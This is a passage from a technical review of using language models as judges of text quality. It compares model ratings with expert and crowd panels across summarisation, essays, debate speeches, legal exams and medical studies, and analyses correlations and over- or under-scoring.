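3. Test whether the model's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of using a model. The paper sets it at 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
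4. Repeat for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three experts score a summary 3, 4 and 5, and the model scores it 4. The model's root-mean-square distance from the first two experts' scores is √[(1² + 0²) / 2] = 0.71, and the third expert's is √[(2² + 1²) / 2] = 1.58, so the model is closer to them on this summary.

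The allowance lets a model pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it would replace. If the model is closer on 30% of items, the expert is closer on 40%, and they tie on the rest, their shares are 60% and 70%. With 300 items, the expert's lead of 10 points is significantly smaller than the allowance of 20 (p = 0.02 before the correction), so the model wins. With 100 items and the same percentages, p is 0.12 and the model loses. A pass therefore means that the model is not much worse than another expert, and a model may fail only because the sample was small.

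The paper tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. At least one combination of model and prompt passed on nine of them. On SummEval, no model passed until the prompt included four examples with human scores. When the paper split SummEval by dimension, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and consistency.

The test measures distance, so it depends on the level of the scores as well as their order. On SummEval, Mistral-v3 had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o. But Mistral-v3 was at least as close to the other experts as the left-out expert was on 62% of ratings, while GPT-4o was on 48%. Mistral-v3 gave high scores about as often as the experts did, so its scores were close to theirs on most summaries. This doesn't show that it could tell a good summary from a bad one, so I would report the test alongside a correlation.

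### One judge and two panels

All these benchmarks take the panel as given, but SummEval has two panels, the three experts and five crowdworkers, who rated the same 1,600 summaries with the same instructions. Narayanan compared one set of model scores with both:

| Dimension | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
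| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

This judge would look moderately good in a paper that compared it with the experts and useless in one that compared it with the crowdworkers. The judge's weakness can't explain the difference, because the experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. Across six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

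Correcting for noise in the crowdworkers' ratings barely changes the judge's correlation with them. A single crowdworker's reliability for coherence was 0.493, so by the Spearman–Brown formula the mean of five has a reliability of 0.83, which limits a judge's correlation with that mean to about 0.91. Dividing the judge's correlation of 0.030 by 0.91 gives 0.033. The correction is small because the crowdworkers agreed with one another, but reliability measures only how much they agreed, so it can't show whether they agreed about coherence.

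Narayanan found a better warning sign in the share of score variation explained by which of the 16 systems wrote the summary. That share was 18% to 34% for the experts, depending on the dimension, but about 1% for the crowd, which is what chance alone would produce, so differences between systems in the crowd's ratings were just noise. The article being summarised explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, compared with about 6% expected by chance, and Narayanan concludes that crowdworkers were responding to something that all the summaries of an article had in common.

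That explanation seems incomplete to me. A reliability of 0.83 means that most of the variation in the crowd's averages was repeatable, and neither the system nor the article accounts for much of it. Most of what the crowdworkers agreed about must therefore have been specific to individual summaries, yet it was almost unrelated to the experts' scores, the judge's scores or the length of the summary. I find it hard to think of a quality like that. The same pattern would appear if the crowd's ratings had at some stage been matched to the wrong summaries of each article. This is only a conjecture, but Narayanan's checks do not rule it out. The reliability figure doesn't either, because five people's ratings of a summary agree equally well whichever text they are matched to afterward.

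Evidence is mixed on whether model ratings track those of experts or non-experts more closely. Bavaresco and colleagues found that, on numerical ratings, all the models they compared correlated more strongly with non-experts than with experts, the reverse of Narayanan's result. But their experts and non-experts rated different datasets, so the tasks may have caused the difference. Narayanan's comparison uses the same items for both groups, which avoids this problem, although it covers only one dataset.

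### Recent results

The broadest recent collection of results is from medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026. Across 13 that reported a correlation between a model judge and human experts, the values ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69.

The median is at best a rough guide, because it combines ten Pearson and three Spearman correlations from tasks that have little in common. GPT-4's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.92 on an exercise in gathering information from patients, while GPT-4o's correlated at 0.48 on the safety of counselling responses. The highest figure, 0.94, is for one dimension of a five-dimension rubric, so some of the spread probably comes from which results were selected.

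Measured agreement also depends on which human reference is used. In one study in the review, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. If three experts give a response a 2, a 3 and a 4, a judge that gives any of those scores agrees with at least one expert.

Three other studies give enough detail to compare dimensions. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment*, Hasan, Epstein and colleagues (2026) had models mark transcripts of clinicians talking to actors who played patients. The human ratings came from those actors, treated as one source, and from four professional actors who watched recordings. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and experienced tutors rate replies to children's mistakes in mathematics.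 In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to score images, job-application messages and humorous acronyms that people had made with a chatbot's help.

| Study | Judge | Human panel | Items | What they rated | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Five rating sources | About 85 (estimated) | Overall communication | r = 0.76 |
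| | | | | Empowering the patient | r = 0.80 |
| | | | | Empathy | r = 0.67 |
| | | | | Being explicit | r = 0.43 |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-4o, mean of ten runs | Six tutors per reply | 40 | Overall quality | ρ = 0.71 |
| | | | | Caring | ρ = 0.79 |
| | | | | Usefulness | ρ = 0.54 |
| | | | | Sounding human | ρ = 0.53 |
| Morabito and colleagues | GPT-5, mean of three runs | Three lab volunteers | 54 per task | Match to a target image | ρ = 0.58 |
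| | | | | Job-application message | ρ = 0.17 |
| | | | | Humorous acronyms | ρ = 0.16 |

(The 85 is an estimate from the width of a confidence interval that Hasan and colleagues report for the judge's agreement with the panel.)

In the first two studies, the overall correlation is much higher than the lowest correlation for a single dimension, so a judge that agrees well with human raters overall may still agree poorly with them on the one quality a user cares about.

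The tutoring study also reports the panel's reliability, which helps show whether rater noise explains the weaker results. For usefulness, the average of the six tutors' ratings had a reliability of 0.82, which limits a model's correlation with that average to about 0.91. For caring, the reliability was about 0.80 and the ceiling 0.89. Because the tutors were about equally consistent on both, noise can't explain why GPT-4o's Pearson correlation was 0.87 for caring but only 0.62 for usefulness. Noise may explain part of the low correlation for sounding human, where the reliability was only about 0.6 and the ceiling about 0.78.

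The estimates are imprecise because they are based on 40 replies. The 95% interval for the Spearman correlation is about 0.25 to 0.74 for usefulness and 0.60 to 0.89 for caring. The correlations may also be higher than they would be for replies from a single source, because these replies came from novices, experts and GPT-4o under several sets of instructions.

### Clarity and informativeness

Clarity often has no scale of its own, so much of the evidence comes from related qualities, and it isn't encouraging. "Being explicit" is the closest of Hasan and colleagues' three skills to clarity. Across ten combinations of model and reasoning setting, the correlation with human ratings was between 0.41 and 0.60 for this skill, compared with 0.67 to 0.80 for empowering the patient. The newest model, GPT-5.4, reached at most 0.43, while the older GPT-4.1 reached 0.60. Hasan and colleagues don't know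 why this skill was harder to judge. The human raters may also have disagreed more about it, which would limit how high the correlation could be, but the paper reports human agreement only for the overall score.

The Report Cards study included clarity as a named criterion. Model ratings aligned weakly to moderately with the volunteers' ratings, but this result is hard to interpret because the volunteers gave most of the texts high scores.

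The results for informativeness, one of four dimensions in the Newsroom summarisation dataset, are somewhat better. Bavaresco and colleagues report an average Spearman correlation of 0.59 for GPT-4o across the four dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.02. None of four values can be more than one and a half standard deviations from their average, so the correlation for informativeness must have been between about 0.56 and 0.62. Llama-3.1-70B had the same average.

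### How much the task matters

Newsroom is part of JUDGE-BENCH, Bavaresco and colleagues' collection of 20 datasets. Running the same models on all of them shows how much the results depend on the task. The table below gives some of GPT-4o's Spearman correlations, averaged over dimensions where a dataset has several. Where the data allowed, the last column gives Bavaresco and colleagues' estimate of how well one person's ratings match the combined ratings.

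| Dataset | What the model rated | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE-GSM8K | Reasoning on school mathematics problems | 0.82 | – |
| Recipe-generation | Machine-written recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Dailydialog | Acceptability of lines of dialogue | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| WMT 2020, English–German | Translations | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Newsroom | News summaries | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| SummEval | News summaries | 0.35 | – |
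| Topical Chat | Chatbot replies | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Persona Chat | Chatbot replies | 0.22 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings averaged 0.50 over all the datasets with numerical ratings, but few of the individual results were close to that. Even two datasets of news summaries gave quite different correlations. No single model was best on every dataset. On SummEval, the open model Mixtral-8x22B reached 0.54, well ahead of GPT-4o.

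How hard a task is for people doesn't explain the pattern. One person's ratings correlated with the combined ratings about equally well for Newsroom and Persona Chat (0.62 and 0.61), but GPT-4o's correlation was 0.59 on Newsroom and 0.22 on Persona Chat. The models were consistently poor at judging how engaging a text was.

All the models also matched human ratings more closely on human-written text than on text from other models. This is a problem because most users of LLM judges want to evaluate machine-written text. These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better on many of the datasets. But the results from 2026 vary just as widely, so a high correlation on one task is still weak evidence of a high correlation on another.

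### Do models match human raters?

Papers often claim that a model judge agrees with people as well as people agree with one another, as Morabito and colleagues do for GPT-5. Its correlation with the human panel's mean rating averaged 0.301, compared with 0.298 between pairs of human raters. They call human agreement "the practical ceiling" for an automated scorer.

This is the uneven comparison described earlier, between a judge measured against a mean of three people and people measured in pairs. Spearman–Brown gives approximate figures for a fairer one:

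| Task | Two people | Judge and panel mean | Another person and panel mean (expected) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Messages | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Acronyms | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

On images, GPT-5 did slightly better than another volunteer would be expected to. On messages and acronyms, it reached about half of a person's expected correlation, and the ceiling was far above both correlations. Averaging the three tasks hid these differences. But with 54 items per task, the interval for messages runs from about −0.10 to 0.42, so the data can't rule out that GPT-5 judges messages as well as a person does, or that it has no ability to judge them.

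Elangovan and colleagues describe a related problem in which uncertain human ratings can make a model look better than it is. When one person labels an answer acceptable and another labels it unacceptable, their agreement on that answer is zero, but a coin toss between the two labels is certain to match one of them. If a dataset contains enough of these cases, even random labels can seem to agree with people better than people agree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues found this effect in a simulation with two artificial raters, where the random labels looked bad only once most items had consistent human labels.

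They then divided real data by how far the human raters agreed. For coherence in SummEval, with Mistral Large 2 as the judge, the results were:

| Summaries | Alpha, between experts | Alpha, judge and expert median | Spearman's ρ, judge and expert median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| All three experts gave different scores (21%) | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| All three experts gave the same score (12%) | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.62 |

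The judge seems almost as good as an expert over all the summaries, but much better on those where the experts disagreed and much worse on those where they were unanimous. Part of its apparent strength comes from using the median of the experts' scores as the reference. Its alpha over all the summaries was 0.49 against the median and 0.42 against a single expert's scores.

The argument is right about the disputed summaries, but the unanimous ones are weaker evidence against the model than they appear. The experts' alpha there is 1.00 because Elangovan and colleagues chose summaries on which the experts agreed perfectly. A fourth expert would not have matched them perfectly either. A fairer test would select the summaries on which two experts agreed, then compare both the model and the third expert with those two. The model's rank correlation was slightly higher on the unanimous summaries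 than on the others, as one would expect if it had some skill. Its alpha probably fell because it hardly ever gave the top score, which the experts often gave.

Noisy human ratings make it harder for a model to pass the alternative annotator test. When the remaining people disagree, it is harder to tell whether the model or the left-out person is closer to them, so a result in the model's favor is less likely to be statistically significant. Random labels, which could pass a careless comparison of correlations, would have more trouble passing this test.

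Some claims of human-level agreement do hold up. In JUDGE-BENCH, GPT-4o came close to one person's agreement with the combined ratings on Newsroom and exceeded it on recipes. The best recent case is the clinical study, where Hasan and colleagues ran a leave-one-rater-out comparison on the overall score:

| Rater | Pearson's r with the others |
|---|---|
| Observer 2 | 0.83 |
| Observer 0 | 0.81 |
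| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 |
| Patient actors | 0.68 |
| Observer 3 | 0.64 |
| Observer 1 | 0.63 |

The model was compared with the mean of five human sources, and each human source with the mean of the other four. By the Spearman–Brown formula, this gave the model an advantage of only about 0.01 in correlation. Measured against the same four observers, the model's correlation was 0.72 and the patient actors' was 0.68. The model rated from transcripts alone, without audio or video.

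Hasan and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 from ten configurations using the same ratings they evaluated it on, which tends to overstate agreement. The effect on the correlation is probably small, since three other configurations had slightly higher correlations and GPT-5.4 was chosen partly for its low average error. They also rescaled each rater's scores to a common range, so the study can't show whether the model was harsher or more lenient than the human raters.

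To be "within the human range", a judge also only has to match the least consistent member of the panel, which here meant a correlation of 0.63. For overall communication, GPT-5.4 did better than that and beat three of the five human sources. For being explicit, its correlation was 0.43, and there is no human figure to compare it with.

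## Do models score lower than people?

Models sometimes score much lower than people. On English school essays, most tested models give scores that are lower than those of trained markers by between a tenth and a third of the scale. But models have also given search results, office documents and a legal exam much higher scores than human raters did. Whether models score higher or lower depends on the task, the model and the human panel.

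### Student essays

The best evidence of under-scoring comes from *LLM Judges as Raters*, which found such wide differences in severity between judges of Brazilian exam essays. The study was pre-registered, which means that its author fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Twelve judges each scored 977 Portuguese essays three times. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from a public collection called ASAP, which covers several writing tasks set for American school students. (The twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through.) The signed gaps, as percentages of the score range, were:

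| Judge | Portuguese essays | English essays |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −2.3 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −4.0 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | −5.5 | −16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.6 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | −6.3 | −16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −10.1 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.7 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −13.7 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.7 | −17.8 |
| Nova Lite | −14.8 | −21.9 |
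| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −18.9 | −18.4 |

On the Portuguese essays, 11 of the 12 judges scored lower than the human reference. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the judges ranged from 30 points above the reference to 189 points below it, and averaged 88 points below. Their correlations with the human scores were all similar, so comparing correlations would not have identified the harsh judges.

The human scores are a weak baseline, though. Students had sent the essays to correction websites for practice, and the collection has only one set of scores per essay, with no record of who gave them. If the websites marked generously to encourage their users, an accurate judge would look harsh. The human scores determine whether a judge counts as harsh or lenient, but they don't affect the 219-point spread between the judges.

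The English results are firmer because two trained raters marked every essay. All 11 judges scored lower than the raters' average on all four writing tasks, by 1.1% to 42.3% of the range. The two raters' averages differed by no more than 1.0% on any task. Averaged over the judges, the shortfall was 24%, 14%, 31% and 8% on the four tasks, so the task mattered about as much as the judge.

Gaps of this size have serious consequences when there is a pass mark. On the first task, scored from 1 to 6, the study set the pass mark at 4 and took one human rater's decisions as correct. By that standard, the typical judge wrongly failed 66% of all the essays, while the other human rater wrongly failed 4%.

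A judge could give low scores and still rank essays well. On the fourth task, every judge scored the essays lower than the raters did, but the best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with one rater's, compared with 0.62 between the two raters.

The judges' severity in the table's two columns is only weakly related, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.32 across the 11 judges that scored both sets. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, was the only lenient judge in Portuguese but was harsher than most in English. Rewording the English rubric also changed the order of the judges considerably, although rewording the Portuguese one barely did. Severity therefore seems to depend on the judge, the rubric and the set of essays together, so a user can't predict it from the model alone.

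The panel behind these averages had no models from OpenAI or Google. The author chose essays to cover the full range of human scores. On some tasks the gap varied with essay quality, so an ordinary class's essays might give a different average.

An older study of the same collection found the same direction. Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, gave two models the students' instructions and the raters' rubric. The models were gpt-3.5-turbo, which then ran ChatGPT, and Llama 2 70B. The first task asked eighth-graders for their opinions on computers, and the second asked seventh-graders to write about patience. The average scores were:

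| Task | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | ChatGPT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion essay (1–6) | 4.26 | 4.27 | 1.90 | 3.62 |
| Narrative (0–15) | 8.02 | 8.04 | 2.07 | 2.66 |

ChatGPT scored the opinion essays about 2.4 points lower than the raters did. Its scores were also a poor guide to which essays were better, correlating at 0.23 with the first rater's. Llama 2 did much better, scoring 0.65 points below the raters with a correlation of 0.59, but it never gave an essay more than a 4, so its scores could not have identified the best ones.

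Both models scored roughly six points lower than the human raters on the narratives, where Llama 2's correlation with the raters dropped to about 0.4. That gap may be a larger share of the range than it appears, because Kundu and Barbosa give the maximum as 15, but no human score was above 12, and *LLM Judges as Raters* treats the range for the same task as 12 points.

These models are now obsolete, but the newer judges also scored both tasks lower than the human raters did, by 24% and 31% of the range on average. However, the two studies used the same essays and human raters. If those raters were lenient, both studies would show under-scoring for that reason, and testing more models would not correct for it.

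### Debate speeches

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 631 opening debate speeches, averaging about 600 words each. The speeches came from research on Project Debater, an IBM system built to argue against people. Expert human debaters gave 152 of them, and various automatic systems produced the rest, some by stringing together arguments that people had written. Fifteen annotators had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side, and the models received essentially the same instructions.

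Models with more than about 7 billion parameters ranked the speeches much as people did but generally gave lower scores. The gap was mostly in the synthetic speeches. Qwen2.5-72B gave the human debaters an average of about 4, close to the annotators' average. It gave speeches written by GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points lower than the annotators did. The gap was smaller for speeches assembled from human-written arguments.

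An average over all the speeches would hide this. With the same judge and annotators, the gap would be almost zero on a test set of only the human debaters' speeches and nearly half the scale on a test set of only GPT-2's. The other strong judges followed a similar pattern. For the best judge from each of five model families, average scores per source correlated with the human averages at 0.85 to 0.92.

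The synthetic speeches came from systems that were already old in 2025. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 write new speeches on the same topics, the strong judges rated them above the human experts' speeches, so the result doesn't mean that models score machine-written text low in general.

Sternlicht and colleagues measured agreement in two ways, and the two measures ranked the judges differently. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher weighted kappa than Llama-3.1-70B but a lower Kendall's tau-c. A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose people give six speeches the scores 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5:

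| Judge | Scores | Signed gap | Tau-c | Quadratically weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | −2 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| B | 3, 4, 3, 5, 4, 5 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Judge A has the higher tau-c because it orders the speeches perfectly, although it scores them two points too low. Judge B makes several mistakes in the order but gives the same mix of scores as people, so its kappa is higher. In the study, judges whose score distributions were most like the human one tended to do well on kappa even when their rankings were mediocre.

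Sternlicht and colleagues attribute this to kappa's correction for chance agreement. That plays a part, but the simpler reason is that scoring consistently lower than people reduces a judge's kappa but not its tau-c. Kappa was also noisier because it compared each judge with individual annotators, using pairs of annotators who had at least 50 speeches in common, while tau-c compared each judge with the average of 15 annotators over all the speeches.

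A high kappa doesn't guarantee a small gap between model and human scores. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with individual annotators better than they agreed with one another, even though it scored one whole class of speeches almost two points lower than they did. Individual annotators disagree so often that a consistent model can have higher average agreement even when its scores for one kind of text are far off.

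### Studies in which models scored higher

Several studies have found that models score higher than people, some by very large margins. Two of these studies used small models. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to rate how relevant passages were to search queries. The human grades came from two years of a search-engine competition and ran from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant).

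Every model gave higher grades than the human assessors in both years, by 0.46 to 0.90 points on average. The models graded 45% to 67% of passages too high and 5% to 12% too low. When they overrated an irrelevant passage, they usually gave it partial credit and rarely a perfect grade.

Part of this asymmetry comes from the scale. A passage that people graded 0 can't get a lower grade, so any error on it must be upward. The models could tell good passages from bad ones reasonably well when they had to choose between two. When a model chose the same passage in both orders of presentation, it was right about 85% to 93% of the time.

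*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* compared the other small judges, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with nine people who rated the same 300 answers from a tiny version of GPT-2. On a scale of 0 to 100, Llama-3-8B's average score was 23.0 points higher than the people's, and Qwen2.5-7B's was 9.5 points higher. Llama-3-8B's mean absolute error was 27.7 points, so most of its disagreement with people came from scoring higher overall. It gave 97% of the answers the same score in all three runs, which rules out random variation between runs as the cause.

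The nine annotators agreed with each other almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs. That is far higher than for the subjective ratings in most other studies. This may be because the answers differed in obvious ways, such as being right or wrong. If so, the result is weak evidence about judging style or clarity.

This result differs from the one for debate speeches. Both studies included text from GPT-2, but Qwen2.5-72B scored it far lower than people did, while the two small judges scored it higher. Judge size could explain the difference, but so could the tasks and the human panels, which also differed.

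Small judges are not the only ones that over-score. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, ran a field experiment at the clothing retailer Gap in which employees used an AI assistant to write two kinds of document. GPT-4o-mini graded the documents, and eight trained raters, working in pairs, checked a sample without seeing its scores. For the 61 documents that two people finished rating, the averages were:

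| Document | Possible scores | Human average | GPT-4o-mini | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for adopting AI | 2–22 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 0.79 |
| Reply to concerns about AI | 4–20 | 11.8 | 17.3 | 0.58 |

The gaps of 4.2 and 5.5 points amount to 21% and 34% of the possible range. In the full experiment, the model gave 68% of the second kind of document a perfect 20, so its scores could hardly distinguish good replies from excellent ones. A stronger judge would probably not have fixed this, since GPT-4o's scores were only 0.34 points lower on the 176 documents it also graded.

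The human ratings here are a rough standard, since the two people in a pair often disagreed. Farach and colleagues also report weighted kappas of −0.40 and −0.21 between the model and the two raters in a pair, which are hard to reconcile with the positive rank correlations. But the averages are much simpler to calculate, and rating noise is unlikely to explain a gap of four or five points.

In the most dramatic case, GPT-4o marked answers to a Polish legal exam much higher than the official examiners did. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for the board that hears disputes over public contracts. The official examining committee marked the models' written judgments, and so did GPT-4o, using the committee's criteria and a correct legal analysis for comparison. The committee gave the three judgments 37, 30 and 8 points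 out of 100, while GPT-4o gave them 88, 90 and 85.

With a pass mark of 50, GPT-4o would have passed all three texts and the committee would have failed them. The gaps of 51 to 77 points are too large to attribute to strict marking. The committee found that the models had cited provisions that didn't exist or didn't apply, and GPT-4o largely missed these errors. Three texts are too few to estimate how lenient GPT-4o is in general.

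Over-scoring can also be mild. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to explain which types of merchant are risky for a payment company, then to score one another's explanations and their own. Twenty-six people from the payments industry scored the same explanations on a scale of 1 to 10. The models' scores were on average 0.46 points higher than the people's, and they were higher in 23 of the 25 combinations of judge and text.

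Self-ratings explain little of that average gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored their own work more than a point higher than the experts did, but the average gap is still about +0.42 without the five self-ratings. Many experts took part, but they rated only five sets of explanations, so the result may not hold for other texts.

GPT-5.1's scores were the closest to the experts'. It gave its own explanations 8.80, while the experts gave them 8.81. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet's explanations, GPT-5.1 gave 9.02 and the experts gave 8.88. These are the clearest near-zero gaps in any of the studies, although they cover just two texts.

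### The gaps on one scale

The table below shows each gap as a percentage of the range. It also shows where the human average fell in that range, from 0% (the lowest possible score) to 100% (the highest). A few rows come from studies described in earlier sections.

| Study | Texts | Judge | Human panel | Human average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Alternative Annotator Test* | News summaries, fluency | Gemini-Pro | Experts | 95% | about −48% |
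| *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making* | Business advice | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 managers | 90% | −26% |
| Wang and colleagues | Merchant risk | Five leading models | 26 experts | 81% | +5% |
| Sternlicht and colleagues | Human debaters' speeches | Qwen2.5-72B | 15 annotators per speech | about 75% | about 0% |
| Han and colleagues | Interpretations of interviews | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Four trained evaluators | 69% | about +23% |
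| Chiang and Lee | Stories, cohesion | ChatGPT | Three teachers | 69% | −18% |
| Chiang and Lee | Stories, cohesion | text-davinci-003 | Three teachers | 69% | +17% |
| Kundu and Barbosa | Opinion essays | ChatGPT | Two raters | 65% | −47% |
| Kundu and Barbosa | Opinion essays | Llama 2 | Two raters | 65% | −13% |
| Sternlicht and colleagues | GPT-2 speeches | Qwen2.5-72B | 15 annotators per speech | about 60% | nearly −50% |
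| Kundu and Barbosa | Narratives | ChatGPT | Two raters | 54% | −40% |
| Kundu and Barbosa | Narratives | Llama 2 | Two raters | 54% | −36% |
| Farach and colleagues | Replies to concerns | GPT-4o-mini | Pairs of trained raters | 49% | +34% |
| Farach and colleagues | AI adoption plans | GPT-4o-mini | Pairs of trained raters | 38% | +21% |
| Karp and colleagues | Legal judgments | GPT-4o | Exam committee | 25% | +63% |
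| *LLM Judges as Raters* | Portuguese essays | 12 models | Website markers | – | −19% to +3% |
| *LLM Judges as Raters* | English essays | 11 models | Two trained raters | – | −31% to −12% |
| Yu and colleagues | Search results | Four small models | Trained assessors | – | +15% to +30% |
| *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* | GPT-2 answers | Llama-3-8B | Nine annotators | – | +23% |
| *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* | GPT-2 answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Nine annotators | – | +10% |

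In the rows with a known human average, the model always scored higher than people when their average was in the lower half of the scale, and usually scored lower when it was in the upper half. Some of this is due to the limits of the scale, since a model can't score far above a human average of 4.8 out of 5 or far below one of 25 out of 100.

The pattern is only a hint, because the lower half has just three rows from two studies, and both studies used models from OpenAI's GPT-4o family. The upper half also has exceptions. Chiang and Lee's two judges came from the same company and rated the same stories, but one scored too low by 18% of the range and the other too high by 17%.

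Gaps measured as percentages of the range are also not fully comparable across tasks. Raters use a legal exam's 100-point scale and a search grade's 0-to-3 scale differently, so a gap of 20% may matter a lot on one and little on the other. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Llama's gap on the first year's data fell from 19% of the range to 8% on a yes-or-no version of the relevance question.

### Clarity, informativeness and other dimensions

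An overall gap can hide opposite gaps on separate dimensions. The Polish exam shows this best, because both the committee and GPT-4o filled in the same marking scheme. The scores below are for the judgments by GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, in that order:

| Criterion (maximum) | Committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0, 0, 0 | 28, 28, 28 |
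| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5, 8, 4 | 27, 27, 25 |
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18, 10, 1 | 15, 18, 15 |
| Flow of logic (10) | 7, 5, 0 | 10, 9, 9 |
| Legal terminology (5) | 3, 3, 0 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Vocabulary (2) | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Clarity (2) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Style (1) | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

More than three quarters of the total gap comes from the first two criteria, which require knowledge of the law and the case. There was no gap on clarity and vocabulary. On construction, GPT-4o even gave GPT-4.1's judgment a lower score than the committee did (15 points versus 18).

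This is a rare signed gap for clarity scored separately, but it is very weak evidence. It covers only three texts, and the maximum score is 2 points, so the smallest possible difference between two scores is half the scale's range.

Ratings of related qualities provide a little more evidence. In the table of gaps above, Gemini-Pro scored the fluency of news summaries lower than people did, and ChatGPT scored the cohesion of stories lower, but text-davinci-003 scored the same stories higher than people did. All three models are old, so these results are only weak evidence of how a current model would rate clarity.

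In *COMPREHEND*, GPT-5.4 mini scored descriptions lower than crowdworkers did on informativeness for examples inside the group, which was the paper's one exception. The examples were user requests, and informativeness was the percentage of a request's important information that the group's description kept.

The judge scored lower than the workers when a description should have covered the request and they were rating how much it had left out. The judge may have noticed more omissions than the workers did, or it may have counted minor details as important. The comparison was small, so the difference could also be partly due to chance. The ratings measured coverage, and a definition of informativeness that rewarded concrete detail might give a different result.

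Komarla (2026), in *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?*, found a similar pattern in a stricter setting. The study used a language model to write 30 reports on racial disparities in California prison sentences, for lawyers to use in court. People with university training in statistics and an LLM judge both scored the reports from 0 to 1 on whether they explained the evidence properly:

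| What the report should explain | People | Judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval of the odds ratio | 0.80 | 0.79 | −0.01 |
| Confidence interval of the relative risk | 0.80 | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| Whether the statistical methods agree | 0.78 | 0.69 | −0.09 |
| Sample size behind the odds ratio | 0.61 | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| Sample size behind the relative risk | 0.61 | 0.49 | −0.12 |

The judge scored furthest below the people on whether a report explained the limitations of its dataset, such as the missing records of juvenile offenders. The judge and the people nearly agreed on confidence intervals, where a report only had to describe a number it had been given, but the gaps were wider where the report had to add a caveat about the data. The dimensions that required a caveat are closer to completeness than to clarity, so along with *COMPREHEND* they give some reason to expect low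 scores when a judge has to decide whether a text has left something out.

The legal exam showed the opposite on substance, so this can't be a general rule. Its texts contained plenty of legal argument, but it was wrong. A judge may mark down missing caveats but fail to detect false citations.

In the managers' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably gave lower scores than the managers on all four dimensions, but by different amounts. It scored about half a point lower on how actionable the advice was. Its average shortfall across the four dimensions was 1.05 points, so it must have averaged about 1.2 points lower on the other three. Adding 1.05 points to all four scores would therefore make the actionability scores too high.

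### How far the claim holds

The claim that models score lower than people is well supported for only one task, marking English school essays. The two ASAP studies tested 13 old and new models from several companies, and all of them gave lower scores than the trained raters, but the essays came from a single collection. The claim is next best supported for strong models judging crude synthetic speeches and for fluency ratings of news summaries, where the experts gave almost everything the top score.

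No type of model consistently scores higher or lower than people. Small open models gave higher scores than people did to search results and GPT-2's answers, but GPT-4o and the five leading models in the merchant study also gave higher scores on their tasks. Llama 3.3 70B was slightly lenient on one set of essays and severe on the other. Nobody can check a claim such as "Claude is a harsh marker" unless it names the task and the rubric.

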